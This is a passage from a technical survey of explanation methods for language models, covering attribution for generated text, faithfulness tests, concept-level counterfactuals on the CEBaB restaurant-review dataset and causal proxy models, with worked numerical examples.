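*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested newer models and replaced the human participants with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini received a passage, a question and the answer from a model such as Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, and had to predict that model's answer to another question about the same passage. Telling GPT-5-mini the highest-scored token from the first answer changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling it the highest-scored sentence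 raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 points. A single token without its score conveys little, which puts tokens at a disadvantage in this test, but naming three tokens helped only slightly. The test also measures something different from Ye and colleagues' swaps, because the second question was a separate question about the passage, not the first question with one thing changed.

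## What changes when the model generates text?

A classifier makes one prediction about a text, so it is usually clear what an attribution explains. A generative model makes one prediction per token. It reads the prompt x, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y₁, …, y_T is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

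Predicting each token is a classification with the vocabulary as its labels, so any attribution method for classifiers can explain it. But a 300-token answer has 300 such explanations, and every token after the first depends partly on tokens the model generated itself.

### Why did the model write "good"?

Suppose a model reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. The service was" and continues with "not good". We hide one word at a time and record how far the log-probability of each generated token falls. Say "not" has a probability of 0.6 with the full prompt and 0.1 without "rude". "Rude" then scores ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 for that token. Once the model has written "not", "good" has a probability of 0.5 whether or not "rude" is visible, but only 0.05 if "not" is hidden. With similar invented figures for "service", the scores are:

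| Hidden word | Score for "not" | Score for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| rude | 1.79 | 0 |
| service | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| not | – | 2.30 |

A heat map for "good" would shade "not" darkly and leave "rude" unshaded, which is correct because "rude" made no further difference once "not" was there. But the complaint about the waiter still influenced the answer, since it is the main reason the model wrote "not". Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from such a map that the complaint had no influence. A developer who wants to know why a summary contains a false detail could make the same mistake. If the highest scores fall on the preceding words of the summary, the developer may attribute the detail to the model's habits when a passage in the source document is responsible.

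Nguyen argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the user specifies five things, which together make up the attribution contract: the quantity to explain (such as a logit or a log-probability), what stays fixed, which output the scores concern, how the model generates text, and which features may receive a score. In the example, three contracts give three answers:

- If the scores explain "good" and every earlier token may receive credit, "not" comes first.
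- If they explain "good" but "not" stays fixed and only the prompt may receive credit, "service" gets all of it.
- If they explain "not good" as a whole and only the prompt may receive credit, "rude" comes first, with 1.79 against 1.39 for "service".

With leave-one-out, holding "not" fixed only removes its row from the table. With integrated gradients, it also changes the other scores, because the path from the baseline would otherwise change "not" and the prompt together. Nguyen measured this on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, using short answers to 120 factual questions. The generated tokens received 29% of the total attribution, slightly more than the question (25%). Much of the rest went to formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed, the new ranking of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one.

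Even switching from a token's probability to its log-probability changed the ranking, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.47. The two quantities weight the points along the path differently, as logits and probabilities do in a classifier.

### Adding up the scores

Most attribution methods for generated text score the prompt separately for each generated token, discard any scores on earlier generated tokens and add up the rest. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call this row attribution and object that it ignores how generated tokens influence one another.

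For leave-one-out, the objection applies only when we want to explain part of the answer. Hiding "rude" lowers the probability of "not good" from 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and ln(0.30/0.05) is 1.79, exactly the sum of the two scores for "rude". The summed scores therefore capture the full effect on the whole answer. But for one part of an answer, such as the last line of a calculation, row attribution misses any effect the prompt had through earlier lines.

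Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, passes the credit given to generated tokens back to the prompt. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1. In the example, 77% of the credit for "good" then goes to "not" and 23% to "service", while 72% of the credit for "not" goes to "rude" and 28% to "service". CAGE divides the 77% that went to "not" in those same proportions, so "rude" gets 0.77 × 0.72 ≈ 0.55 of the credit for "good", and "service" gets the remaining 0.45.

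They applied CAGE to five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scoring sentences instead of tokens to save computation. In deletion tests, CAGE beat row attribution in all 80 comparisons in the main text, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on a set of mathematics problems. Two of the five methods delete sentences in the same way as the test, which favours them, but CAGE also improved integrated gradients, which doesn't delete sentences.

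Another test added irrelevant sentences to the mathematics problems and measured how many relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. The best result for any method and model was 0.635, and integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B reached only about 0.15 with or without CAGE. Equal shares may be the wrong standard, though, because a model need not rely equally on every relevant sentence. CAGE also can't show that part of a prompt counted against the answer, because it discards negative scores.

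### Integrated gradients on large models

Computing separate integrated-gradients scores for each token of a 300-token answer takes 60,000 forward and backward passes, at 200 steps per token. If only their sum matters and the answer stays fixed, 200 passes are enough, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. CAGE, however, needs the separate scores. Even 200 passes are a burden for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers use fewer steps. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* used 16 to limit memory use, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues had found necessary.

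More steps do not always bring the scores closer to their required total. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. As the embeddings move along the path, the router switches sub-networks and the output jumps, but gradients don't capture these jumps. Nguyen found that the scores missed the required total by a median of 56% of the change in output with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Keeping the router's original choices along the whole path reduced the 200-step error to 17%.

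The rankings were still useful, beating random rankings on 91% of generated tokens when Nguyen deleted the highest-scored tokens first and on 78% when Nguyen restored them first. The sizes of the scores are harder to trust, since a score of 0.5 no longer represents half a unit of output. Nguyen is formally correct that integrated gradients without completeness falls outside Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, but failing to add up doesn't make the scores any better at predicting what the model would do with a changed text.

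### Faithfulness tests on decoder models

A faithfulness test on generated text can keep the original answer or let the model write a new one. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the answer and recomputes its probability. This requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) has the model write a new answer from an altered input, then uses another model to judge whether the new text supports the original sentence. But a model may write much the same text, such as a biography, using what it learned in training, even when the relevant sentence is missing from its input.

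*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found a flaw in Soft-NS and Soft-NC, two popular tests that use probabilities. They are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that keep or remove each token at random, with a probability equal to its score. A method with higher average scores therefore keeps more words in the sufficiency test. On long film reviews, random scores kept an expected 80 words and integrated gradients kept 18, so random scores got a better sufficiency result (0.132) than all six established methods in the comparison (0.032 to 0.089).

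The remedy is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half the words on average, while their squares keep 36%. The paper tested eight methods this way on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, averaging over five datasets and a range of shares. On sufficiency, all eight beat random scores on both models. They scored 0.46 to 0.51 on one model, where random scored 0.43, and 0.42 to 0.47 on the other, where random scored 0.37. On comprehensiveness, three of the eight did worse than random on one model, and on the other all eight scored between 0.49 and 0.52, compared with 0.50 for random.

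The methods also tended to beat random scores only when the expected share was above half. People usually look at the few darkest words in a heat map, where this test provides the least support for the methods. Basu and Chakraborty's mixed results on other language models are consistent with this. However, the test replaces removed words with zero vectors, which were never in these models' training inputs, so the test itself may account for some of the weak results.

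Pramanik and colleagues report a much larger difference between methods. On Llama-3.1 70B, their method, HETA, scored 3.7 to 9.9 on Soft-NC, while integrated gradients scored 0.13 on all three datasets. But they used the uncorrected test, so the number of words removed could explain part of the gap.

HETA scores a token by multiplying two quantities. The first measures how much information flows from the token through the attention layers. The second is a weighted sum of the output's second derivatives and the effect of masking the token. Pramanik and colleagues argue that second derivatives reveal influence where the gradient vanishes. That is true of some functions, but not of the toy function min(1, a + b) when both words of praise are present. The function is flat there, so its second derivatives are also zero, and masking either word alone changes nothing. HETA would give both words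 a score of zero, as the plain gradient does.

### Training a model to be explained

In August 2026, the AI company Guide Labs, where Nguyen works, proposed building faithful attribution into a model's training. Its paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, defines faithfulness by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict how much an intervention changes the output's logit, to within a stated tolerance. Validity means that the model's training included interventions of that kind.

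According to the proposal, gradient methods violate the agreement condition because a gradient predicts the effect of removing a word only if the model is roughly linear over that distance, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. Perturbation methods violate the validity condition because the usual fillers are unfamiliar inputs. According to the paper, either kind of method can still succeed on a particular model, but neither is guaranteed to.

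Its own model, Steerling-8B, learned to generate text by filling in masked tokens, which extends Madsen and colleagues' fine-tuning with masks to all of training. A layer in the model represents its final internal state as a sum of contributions from about 33,000 labelled concepts, a larger set of unlabelled ones and a remainder. The step from this sum to the logits is linear, so the contributions add up exactly to each logit, and removing a concept's contribution at that point changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount.

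The scores for input words have weaker support. Steerling-8B computes them by integrated gradients from the mask, which doesn't ensure that they match the effect of masking. Suppose a model has learned what masks mean and computes min(1, a + b), where a and b each stand for a word of praise and equal 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is masked. When both words are present, each scores 0.5, but masking only one of them doesn't change the output. Most points on the path from mask to word are blends of the two, although the paper says the path runs through states the model was trained on. The paper's four interpretability measures all concern concepts, so none tests whether word scores predict the effect of masking. Nguyen measured completeness on Steerling-8B, starting from a zero vector. On the instruction-tuned version, the sum of the scores still differed from the change in output by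 13% after 2,048 steps.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. The paper's comparison of smaller models trained with and without the concept layer is more informative. In that comparison, the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant with scale. All four interpretability measures improved with more computation.

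In Steerling-8B, concepts accounted for 88% of the total size of the contributions to a logit, but this includes unlabelled concepts, which have no names to show a user. When a language model judged whether the labelled concepts promoted words matching their names, the average score was 3.8 out of 5.

An early test of steering illustrates the validity condition. Researchers tried to make the model write about a concept by adding that concept's direction to its internal state. The concept came through slightly more strongly than when the prompt asked for it (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the quality of the writing fell from 1.59 to 0.97, and about a third of the concepts never became active. The paper's explanation is that training had not included such additions. Guide Labs then added a steering phase to the next stage of training.

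### SHAP on features inside a model

Attribution methods can also score a model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns many directions and rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of the few that are active at once. Researchers call these directions features, and many seem to correspond to something people can name. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether SHAP and integrated gradients identify the features that matter in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

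They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the features. After computing each feature's average score over 2,000 sentences, they went into GPT-2 itself, raised 116 features one at a time and measured how far the model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and these shifts, with an asterisk where the result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests:

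| Probe and score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP or integrated gradients | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear, the probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |

The scores modestly predicted how much a feature mattered but did not detectably predict the direction of its effect. On the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another (0.42 to 0.80) much better than they predicted these effects, so their agreement was poor evidence of faithfulness.

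The failure on direction may be due more to the averaging than to SHAP. For a linear probe, SHAP and integrated gradients both score feature j as wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where wⱼ is the probe's weight and μⱼ is the feature's average over 100 background sentences. Averaging these scores over 2,000 sentences gives wⱼ times the difference between two sample averages of the feature, both from the same dataset. That difference should be close to zero, and its sign is largely random. This would explain why the weights alone predicted direction fairly well.

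On individual sentences, SHAP did somewhat better. Among features active in the sentence, its correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. The probes may account for part of the remaining gap, since the scores explain a probe's prediction while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of words.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features whose activity had changed from the others with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.52, about chance, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suspect that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

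## What does a counterfactual text measure that word scores miss?

In "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", the word "excellent" praises both the food and the decor. Nobody can divide its score between the two, so the restaurant's owner can't add up word scores to find out how much the diner's opinion of the food affected the predicted rating.

Rewriting the review avoids this problem. In Abraham and colleagues' versions, a diner with no opinion of the food writes "Excellent decor, but rude waiter", which drops "lobster" but keeps "excellent". A diner who disliked the food writes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Comparing the classifier's output on each version with its output on the original measures the effect of the opinion, whichever words express it.

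### Concept effects

Let x be a review that expresses some value of a concept, such as a negative opinion of the service, and let x′ be the counterfactual text with a different value. The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, is the difference between the explained model's outputs:

ICaCE = N(x′) − N(x).

Strictly, N(x′) should be an average over all the texts the diner might have written, because a happy diner can praise a waiter in many ways, but Abraham and colleagues use a single edited text. The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average ICaCE over many reviews with the same change, for example from bad service to good.

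A five-star classifier outputs five probabilities, so the ICaCE is a list of five changes. Suppose the probabilities, from one star to five, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.20, 0.59 and 0.14 for the lobster review, and 0, 0, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60 for the version with a friendly waiter. The ICaCE is then (−0.02, −0.05, −0.15, −0.24, 0.46).

An explanation method has to estimate this list without seeing the edited review. Its ICaCE error is the distance between its estimate and the measured effect, averaged over many pairs of texts. Abraham and colleagues use three distances:

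- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so it depends on both the direction and the size of the effect.
- The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It ignores size and runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions).
- The norm difference is the gap between the L2 norms, or lengths, of the two lists. It ignores direction.

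For the invented effect above, three bad estimates would have these errors:

| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, half the size | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Right size, opposite direction | 1.09 | 2 | 0 |
| No effect | 0.54 | undefined | 0.54 |

A method could therefore have a perfect norm difference while being wrong about whether a friendly waiter raises or lowers the rating.

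### Building CEBaB

To measure real effects, Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. They asked paid workers to make a review positive or negative about one of four aspects (food, service, ambience or noise), or to remove any mention of it, and to keep everything else the same. These edits brought the dataset to 15,089 texts.

Five workers then labelled each aspect of a text as positive, negative or "can't tell", and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the text expressed what the editor intended.

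The edits are still only approximate counterfactuals. A random sample published with the dataset includes the pair "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The majority labels mark the ambience as negative in the first and unmentioned in the second. The first is rated one star and the second five, so the dataset records a four-star effect of removing a complaint about the ambience. But the editor reversed the diner's opinion of the whole visit.

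Editors also differ from one another. The dataset has 176 pairs of edits of the same review with the same goal, and the ratings within a pair usually differ by no more than one star. Because the measured effects contain this noise, even a perfect explanation method would have an error above zero.

### Silence is about halfway to praise

Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict the star rating, using only one text from each group of related texts so that it could not learn the effects by comparing a review with its edits. They then measured how far the predicted rating moved when they replaced a text with its edited version. The table gives the average changes in stars, with the average changes in people's own ratings in brackets:

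| Aspect | Complaint to praise | Complaint to silence | Praise to silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 (1.84) | 1.00 (1.37) | −0.82 (−1.02) |
| Service | 1.42 (0.98) | 0.89 (0.91) | −0.45 (−0.53) |
| Ambience | 1.27 (0.93) | 0.79 (0.91) | −0.50 (−0.50) |
| Noise | 0.75 (0.72) | 0.44 (0.48) | −0.23 (−0.47) |

Turning a complaint about the food into praise raised BERT's prediction by 1.90 stars, while removing the complaint raised it by only 1.00. Adding praise to a review that didn't mention the food raised it by about 0.82. (The two steps don't add up to exactly 1.90, partly because different reviews contribute to each figure.) A method that can only remove the complaint therefore misses nearly half the effect of turning it into praise. For the other three aspects, removing a complaint had 59 to 63% of the effect of turning it into praise. Across all four aspects, removing praise had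 only 31 to 43% of the effect of turning it into a complaint.

The size of the shortfall depends on the model and the aspect, so no single correction factor would fix it. In people's ratings, dropping a complaint about the service raised the rating almost as much as praising the service did (0.91 against 0.98 stars), but for BERT, praise raised it far more. Measuring the shortfall requires running the model on reviews that contain the praise.

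Removing what a review says about an aspect can also give a different order of importance than replacing it with a complaint. In a favourable review, leaving out the ambience lowered BERT's rating slightly more than leaving out the service (0.50 against 0.45 stars), but a complaint about the service lowered it more than a complaint about the ambience (1.42 against 1.27). Both differences are small, but an owner deciding whether to retrain the waiters or redecorate would reach opposite conclusions from the two comparisons.

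A single score for the complaint can't match both the effect of praising the food instead and the effect of not mentioning it, if those effects differ. Suppose that for one review, praise would add 1.90 stars and not mentioning the food would add 1.00. The errors of any single score on the two effects must then add up to at least 0.90 stars. For example, a score of 1.00 is correct for not mentioning the food but 0.90 too low for praise, while a score of 1.45 is off by 0.45 for each.

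### A mask is not silence

Masking doesn't reliably measure even the smaller effect of not mentioning the food. The words around the gap still give clues to the missing word, as they did when "rude" was masked. Masking "excellent" also removes the praise for the decor.

"Excellent decor, but rude waiter" has neither problem. It is also a kind of text that the classifier has seen in training, since diners often leave an aspect out of their reviews. In CEBaB, the majority label is "can't tell" for food in 2,605 texts and for noise in 5,883. A classifier trained on such reviews can learn what an omission usually implies, for example that a diner who doesn't mention the noise probably wasn't bothered by it. Training a model on masked texts gets it used to masks but doesn't teach it a similar implication, because a random mask is as likely to hide praise as a complaint.

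### Six methods and a borrowed review

Abraham and colleagues used the measured effects to compare six ways of estimating concept effects, none of which learned from the human edits. (Causal proxy models later did.)

Conditional expectation, the simplest method, takes the average output on reviews that praise the food and subtracts the average output on reviews that criticise it, so every review gets the same estimate. The estimate is also likely to be too large, because diners who enjoy the food tend to enjoy the rest of the evening, and the difference includes the effects of both.

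S-Learner reduces this problem by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the explained model's output from the labels of all four aspects. To estimate the effect of better service, it changes the service label from negative to positive, keeps the other three fixed, and compares the regression's two predictions.

The other four methods work on the explained model's internal representation of the text:

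- TCAV finds a direction in the representation that corresponds to a concept and calculates how strongly the output responds to a small step in that direction.
- ConceptSHAP computes Shapley values with concepts in place of words. It measures how much each concept's direction adds to what one can recover of the output.
- INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the concept in the representation, deletes the direction that the classifier uses and repeats this ten times. It then compares the output with and without the deleted directions.
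- CausaLM trains a second version of the language model whose representation should no longer reveal the concept but should keep the aspect most correlated with it.

As a baseline, Gat and colleagues used a real review by another diner in place of a counterfactual. To estimate how a friendly waiter would change the model's output on the lobster review, the baseline predicts the review's four aspect labels, changes the service label to positive and picks a random real review with the resulting labels. Their example of such a match is "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service". The estimate is the model's output on the matched review minus its output on the original.

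These are the errors for BERT with five star ratings, where lower is better:

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Conditional expectation | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random estimate | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

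The matched review clearly had the lowest norm difference, which measures the size of effects. On cosine distance, which measures direction, it did about as well as INLP, given the variation between training runs. On these two measures, Abraham and colleagues are fair to call it the best method at capturing both direction and size. But S-Learner did better on L2 distance, which combines the two, and it also had the lowest L2 error on the other three models they tested (RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM). INLP did poorly on direction for GPT-2, with a cosine distance of 1.00.

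An L2 error of 0.81 is poor in absolute terms. TCAV's errors imply that its estimates were tiny and that the true effects had an average length of about 0.8, so a method that always predicted "no effect" would have had about the same error. The matched review did much better when the classifier only had to separate good reviews from bad ones, with an L2 error of 0.19 compared with about 0.3 for predicting no effect.

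### Was the comparison fair?

The matched review and S-Learner use information about which aspect changes, what it changes to and what the review probably expresses about the other aspects. Conditional expectation uses only information about the change. The remaining four methods don't use the direction of the change, such as whether the food gets better or worse. Abraham and colleagues give this difference in information as a reason for the results. INLP and CausaLM can estimate only the effect of removing a concept, so they weren't designed for a change from complaint to praise.

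TCAV was also at a disadvantage because Abraham and colleagues found its direction for food by separating texts that express an opinion of the food from texts that don't. Praise and complaints both express an opinion, so there is no reason to expect a step along this direction to raise the rating rather than lower it. One would therefore expect TCAV's cosine distance of 1.00, which is the same as for random estimates. ConceptSHAP used the same directions. Both methods might have done better with a direction from bad food to good food, so these results are weak evidence against either method in general.

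The matched review also has a weakness, because its estimate depends on which review is drawn. Gat and colleagues repeated the test with ten matched reviews and averaged the estimates. For BERT, the L2 error fell from 0.81 to 0.68 and the cosine distance from 0.58 to 0.48. Averaging over ten random reviews that shared only the new opinion of the changed aspect gave errors of 0.78 and 0.51, both lower than those of a single matched review. Averaging also reduced the L2 error of matched reviews from about 0.7 to just under 0.6 on the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, neither of which had been trained on the reviews.

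### What CEBaB leaves untested

The comparison did not include gradients, integrated gradients, LIME or SHAP on words. To include them, the researchers would have had to decide which words express the opinion of the food, combine their scores and turn the result into five changes in probability, and the errors would have depended on those choices. ConceptSHAP shares a formula with SHAP, but its bad result is not evidence that SHAP on words would also do badly, because ConceptSHAP never deletes a word.

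S-Learner is the method in the comparison most similar to a word-scoring method. Abraham and colleagues note that, like LIME, it fits a simple model to the outputs of the model being explained. It was among the best methods, which suggests that a simple approximation can work reasonably well when its inputs are concepts and real reviews.

The case against word scores therefore rests on reasoning rather than measurement. It holds whatever the results on CEBaB, but it doesn't show how large a word-scoring method's error would be on these reviews, or whether it would be larger than the matched review's error.

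### Getting the order right

Gat and colleagues propose a requirement that is easier to meet than a small error. An explanation method S is order-faithful for two changes if

E[S(change 1)] > E[S(change 2)] exactly when CaCE(change 1) > CaCE(change 2),

where E is the average over datasets that the same process could have produced. The estimates themselves can be far off. A method that scored the change from complaint to praise at 10 for food and 3 for service would pass for BERT, whose true effects are 1.90 and 1.42 stars. Gat and colleagues consider order-faithfulness necessary for faithfulness, since a method that ranks gender below experience in a hiring model that cares more about gender has misdescribed the model. Toker and colleagues have since turned the requirement into a score that they report next to the ICaCE error.

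The definition doesn't quite fit the hiring example, because it ranks effects by their signed values. Suppose changing an applicant's gender lowers the model's score by 2 and adding experience raises it by 1. The definition then requires experience to rank above gender, although gender changes the score more. Comparing absolute values would solve this.

Gat and colleagues then prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, and that "non-causal" methods can fail to be.

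The positive half assumes that the explained model's output on the approximate counterfactual equals its output on the true one plus an error ε that averages to zero. The errors then cancel when averaged over many texts, so the expected estimate equals the CaCE and the order must be right. The proof takes only a few lines because the assumption already implies most of the result.

Real errors may not cancel out. Removing a complaint raised BERT's rating by an average of 0.89 stars for service and 0.79 for ambience. If editors also tended to make the rest of the review slightly happier when they removed a complaint about ambience, as in the Shorebreak example, and this added 0.15 stars on average, the estimate for ambience would be 0.94, and ambience would wrongly rank above service. The result also applies only to averages, not to the explanation of a single review.

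*TimeSAE* (2026), which explains models of time series, replaces the assumption with a limit on the size of the errors. It summarises this limit as errors smaller than the causal effects, but that wording is too weak to guarantee that the estimates rank the effects correctly. For example, errors of −0.2 and +0.2 are much smaller than true effects of 1.0 and 0.9, yet they produce estimates of 0.8 and 1.1, which reverses the order. To guarantee the order, the sizes of the two errors must add up to less than the gap between the effects.

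### Two classifiers that agree on every review

Suppose that in all our reviews, regular customers praise the service and write "as always", while everyone else complains about the service and never writes "as always". One classifier adds a star when a review praises the service. Another ignores the service and adds a star for "as always". Both add half a star for good food.

The two classifiers agree on every review we have. But if we change only the opinion of the service, the first classifier's rating changes by one star and the second's stays the same. Service matters more than food in the first classifier and less than food in the second. A method that uses only the reviews, their labels and the classifiers' outputs must rank the two concepts in the same order for both classifiers, so it is wrong about one of them.

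Gat and colleagues show how to construct such a case for any process that generates texts. Let d be the amount by which the effect of concept C₁ exceeds that of C₂ in a model f. They add a hidden cause C₀ that fully determines whether C₁ has its old value c₁ or its new value, like being a regular in the example. They also define a second model, which with the signs corrected is

f′ = f + 2d·[C₁ = c₁] − 2d·[C₀ = 0],

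where a bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the data, C₁ = c₁ exactly when C₀ = 0, so the two terms cancel and f′ gives the same outputs as f. Changing C₁ away from c₁ without changing C₀ removes the first term but not the second. This lowers the effect of C₁ by 2d and puts it below that of C₂. The published proof has the plus and minus signs the other way round, which would raise the effect by 2d and leave the order as it was. Swapping them repairs the proof.

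The theorem shows that failure is possible, not that it is common. The construction requires both a hidden cause perfectly correlated with the concept and a model that responds to that cause. In real data, some newcomers praise the waiter, and their reviews would reveal the difference between the two classifiers.

The matched-review baseline fails in this case too. To estimate the effect of good service on a newcomer's review, it needs a review by a newcomer who praised the service. There are none, so it uses a regular's review instead. The second classifier rates that review a star higher than the newcomer's, although the true effect is zero. Gat and colleagues count matching as a way to approximate counterfactuals, but its errors here don't average to zero, so the positive half of the theorem doesn't cover it. They do limit their discussion to cases where the known causes are enough to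 estimate the effect, and a hidden cause like this one violates that condition. A person who rewrote only the remark about the waiter, without adding "as always", would get the right answer for both classifiers.

### Are word scores "non-causal"?

Gat and colleagues define a non-causal method as any function of the observed texts, the model's outputs on them and the values of the concept in question. Conditional expectation fits this definition, but leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP don't, because they also run the model on altered texts. Gradient methods don't fit either, because a derivative can't be determined from the model's outputs on the observed texts.

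The negative half of the theorem therefore doesn't apply to either family of word-scoring methods. In the invented example, deleting "as always" lowers the second classifier's rating and leaves the first's unchanged, so even leave-one-out distinguishes them. The theorem doesn't prove that LIME or integrated gradients is unfaithful.

A similar argument does apply to deletion. As with the two classifiers that differed only in their reaction to "friendly", two models with different concept effects can have the same deletion scores, which could then give the wrong order for one of them. This too shows only that such models can exist. The argument also limits what counterfactual texts can show, because two classifiers that agree on a thousand edited reviews may still differ on the next one. But the results for the edited reviews themselves require no inference, because the model has already run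 on them.

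## How does a causal proxy model work?

Running the classifier on an edited review measures a concept's effect directly, but someone has to write an edited version of every review whose prediction needs explaining. A causal proxy model learns from reviews that already have approximate counterfactuals, and can then estimate concept effects for new reviews that have none.

Wu and colleagues make a copy, P, of the model being explained, N, and train P while leaving N unchanged. They train P to match N's output on a real review. They also train P, given the same review and a signal such as "service becomes positive", to match N's output on the counterfactual text. Only N receives the counterfactual text, so P has to learn to predict N's new output from the original review and the signal.

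### From an evening out to a review

The method assumes a simple causal model of how a diner writes a review. A variable U represents the diner's experience, which affects the text only through the concepts, here the diner's opinions of the food, service, ambience and noise. A second variable, V, represents everything else that affects the text, such as the diner's vocabulary. The counterfactual version of the lobster review changes the opinion of the service to positive and keeps V and the other opinions the same. The wording changes to fit the new opinion, so "but" can become "and".

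The picture is incomplete. For instance, CEBaB has no label for price, so a remark about the bill has to count as part of V even though it comes from the diner's experience.

Wu and colleagues train proxies on either human edits or matched reviews. An editor tries to preserve both V and the other opinions. A matched review has the right opinions but a different V, because another diner wrote it. CEBaB's edits give 19,684 training pairs, and matching gives 74,574 pairs from 1,755 original reviews, about 42 per review.

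Wu and colleagues use each pair in both directions, so P also learns from the lobster review and its friendly version what happens when a compliment to the waiter becomes a complaint.

### A learned token for each change

The simpler version of the method adds a new token to the end of the review. Each change, such as "service becomes positive" or "food becomes unmentioned", has its own token, so four aspects with three possible values each require 12 tokens. Each token starts with a random embedding and gets its meaning from training.

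Training minimises the cross-entropy between N's output probabilities q and P's output probabilities p:

CE(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ.

For a given q, this is smallest when p equals q. With x for the original review, x′ for its approximate counterfactual and t for the token, the two losses are

L_mimic = CE(N(x), P(x))

L_input = CE(N(x′), P(x followed by t)),

and P is trained on L_mimic + 3 L_input. Wu and colleagues also divide the logits by 2 before the softmax, which flattens both sets of probabilities and gives unlikely ratings more weight. The example below leaves this out.

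Suppose the lobster review and its friendly version are a training pair. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

| Model and input | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, lobster review | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| N, friendly version | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| P, lobster review and token, before training | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
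| P, lobster review and token, after training | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

At the start, P is a copy of N, so L_mimic is already as low as it can be. The token means nothing yet, and we can suppose that P ignores it. L_input is then

−(0.05 ln 0.20 + 0.35 ln 0.59 + 0.60 ln 0.14) ≈ 1.44,

while a perfect match would give 0.82. The training step slightly changes P's weights and the token's embedding to reduce the loss. L_mimic becomes important after this, because it stops P from learning to predict five stars whether or not the token is there. After many such steps on thousands of pairs, the output in the last row would give a loss of 0.86.

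Now suppose instead that the lobster review is new and that nobody has written a friendly version. To explain N's prediction, we add the token to the review, run P and subtract N's output on the original:

estimated effect = P(x followed by t) − N(x).

If P gives the probabilities in the last row, the estimated effect is (−0.01, −0.04, −0.12, −0.21, 0.38). The true effect in this example is (−0.02, −0.05, −0.15, −0.24, 0.46). By the estimate, a friendly waiter would raise the average predicted rating by 0.61 stars, while the true increase is 0.77. Like the model that Yang and colleagues trained to predict Shapley values, P gives a prediction rather than a measurement, because N never runs on the friendly version.

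### Learning from other people's reviews

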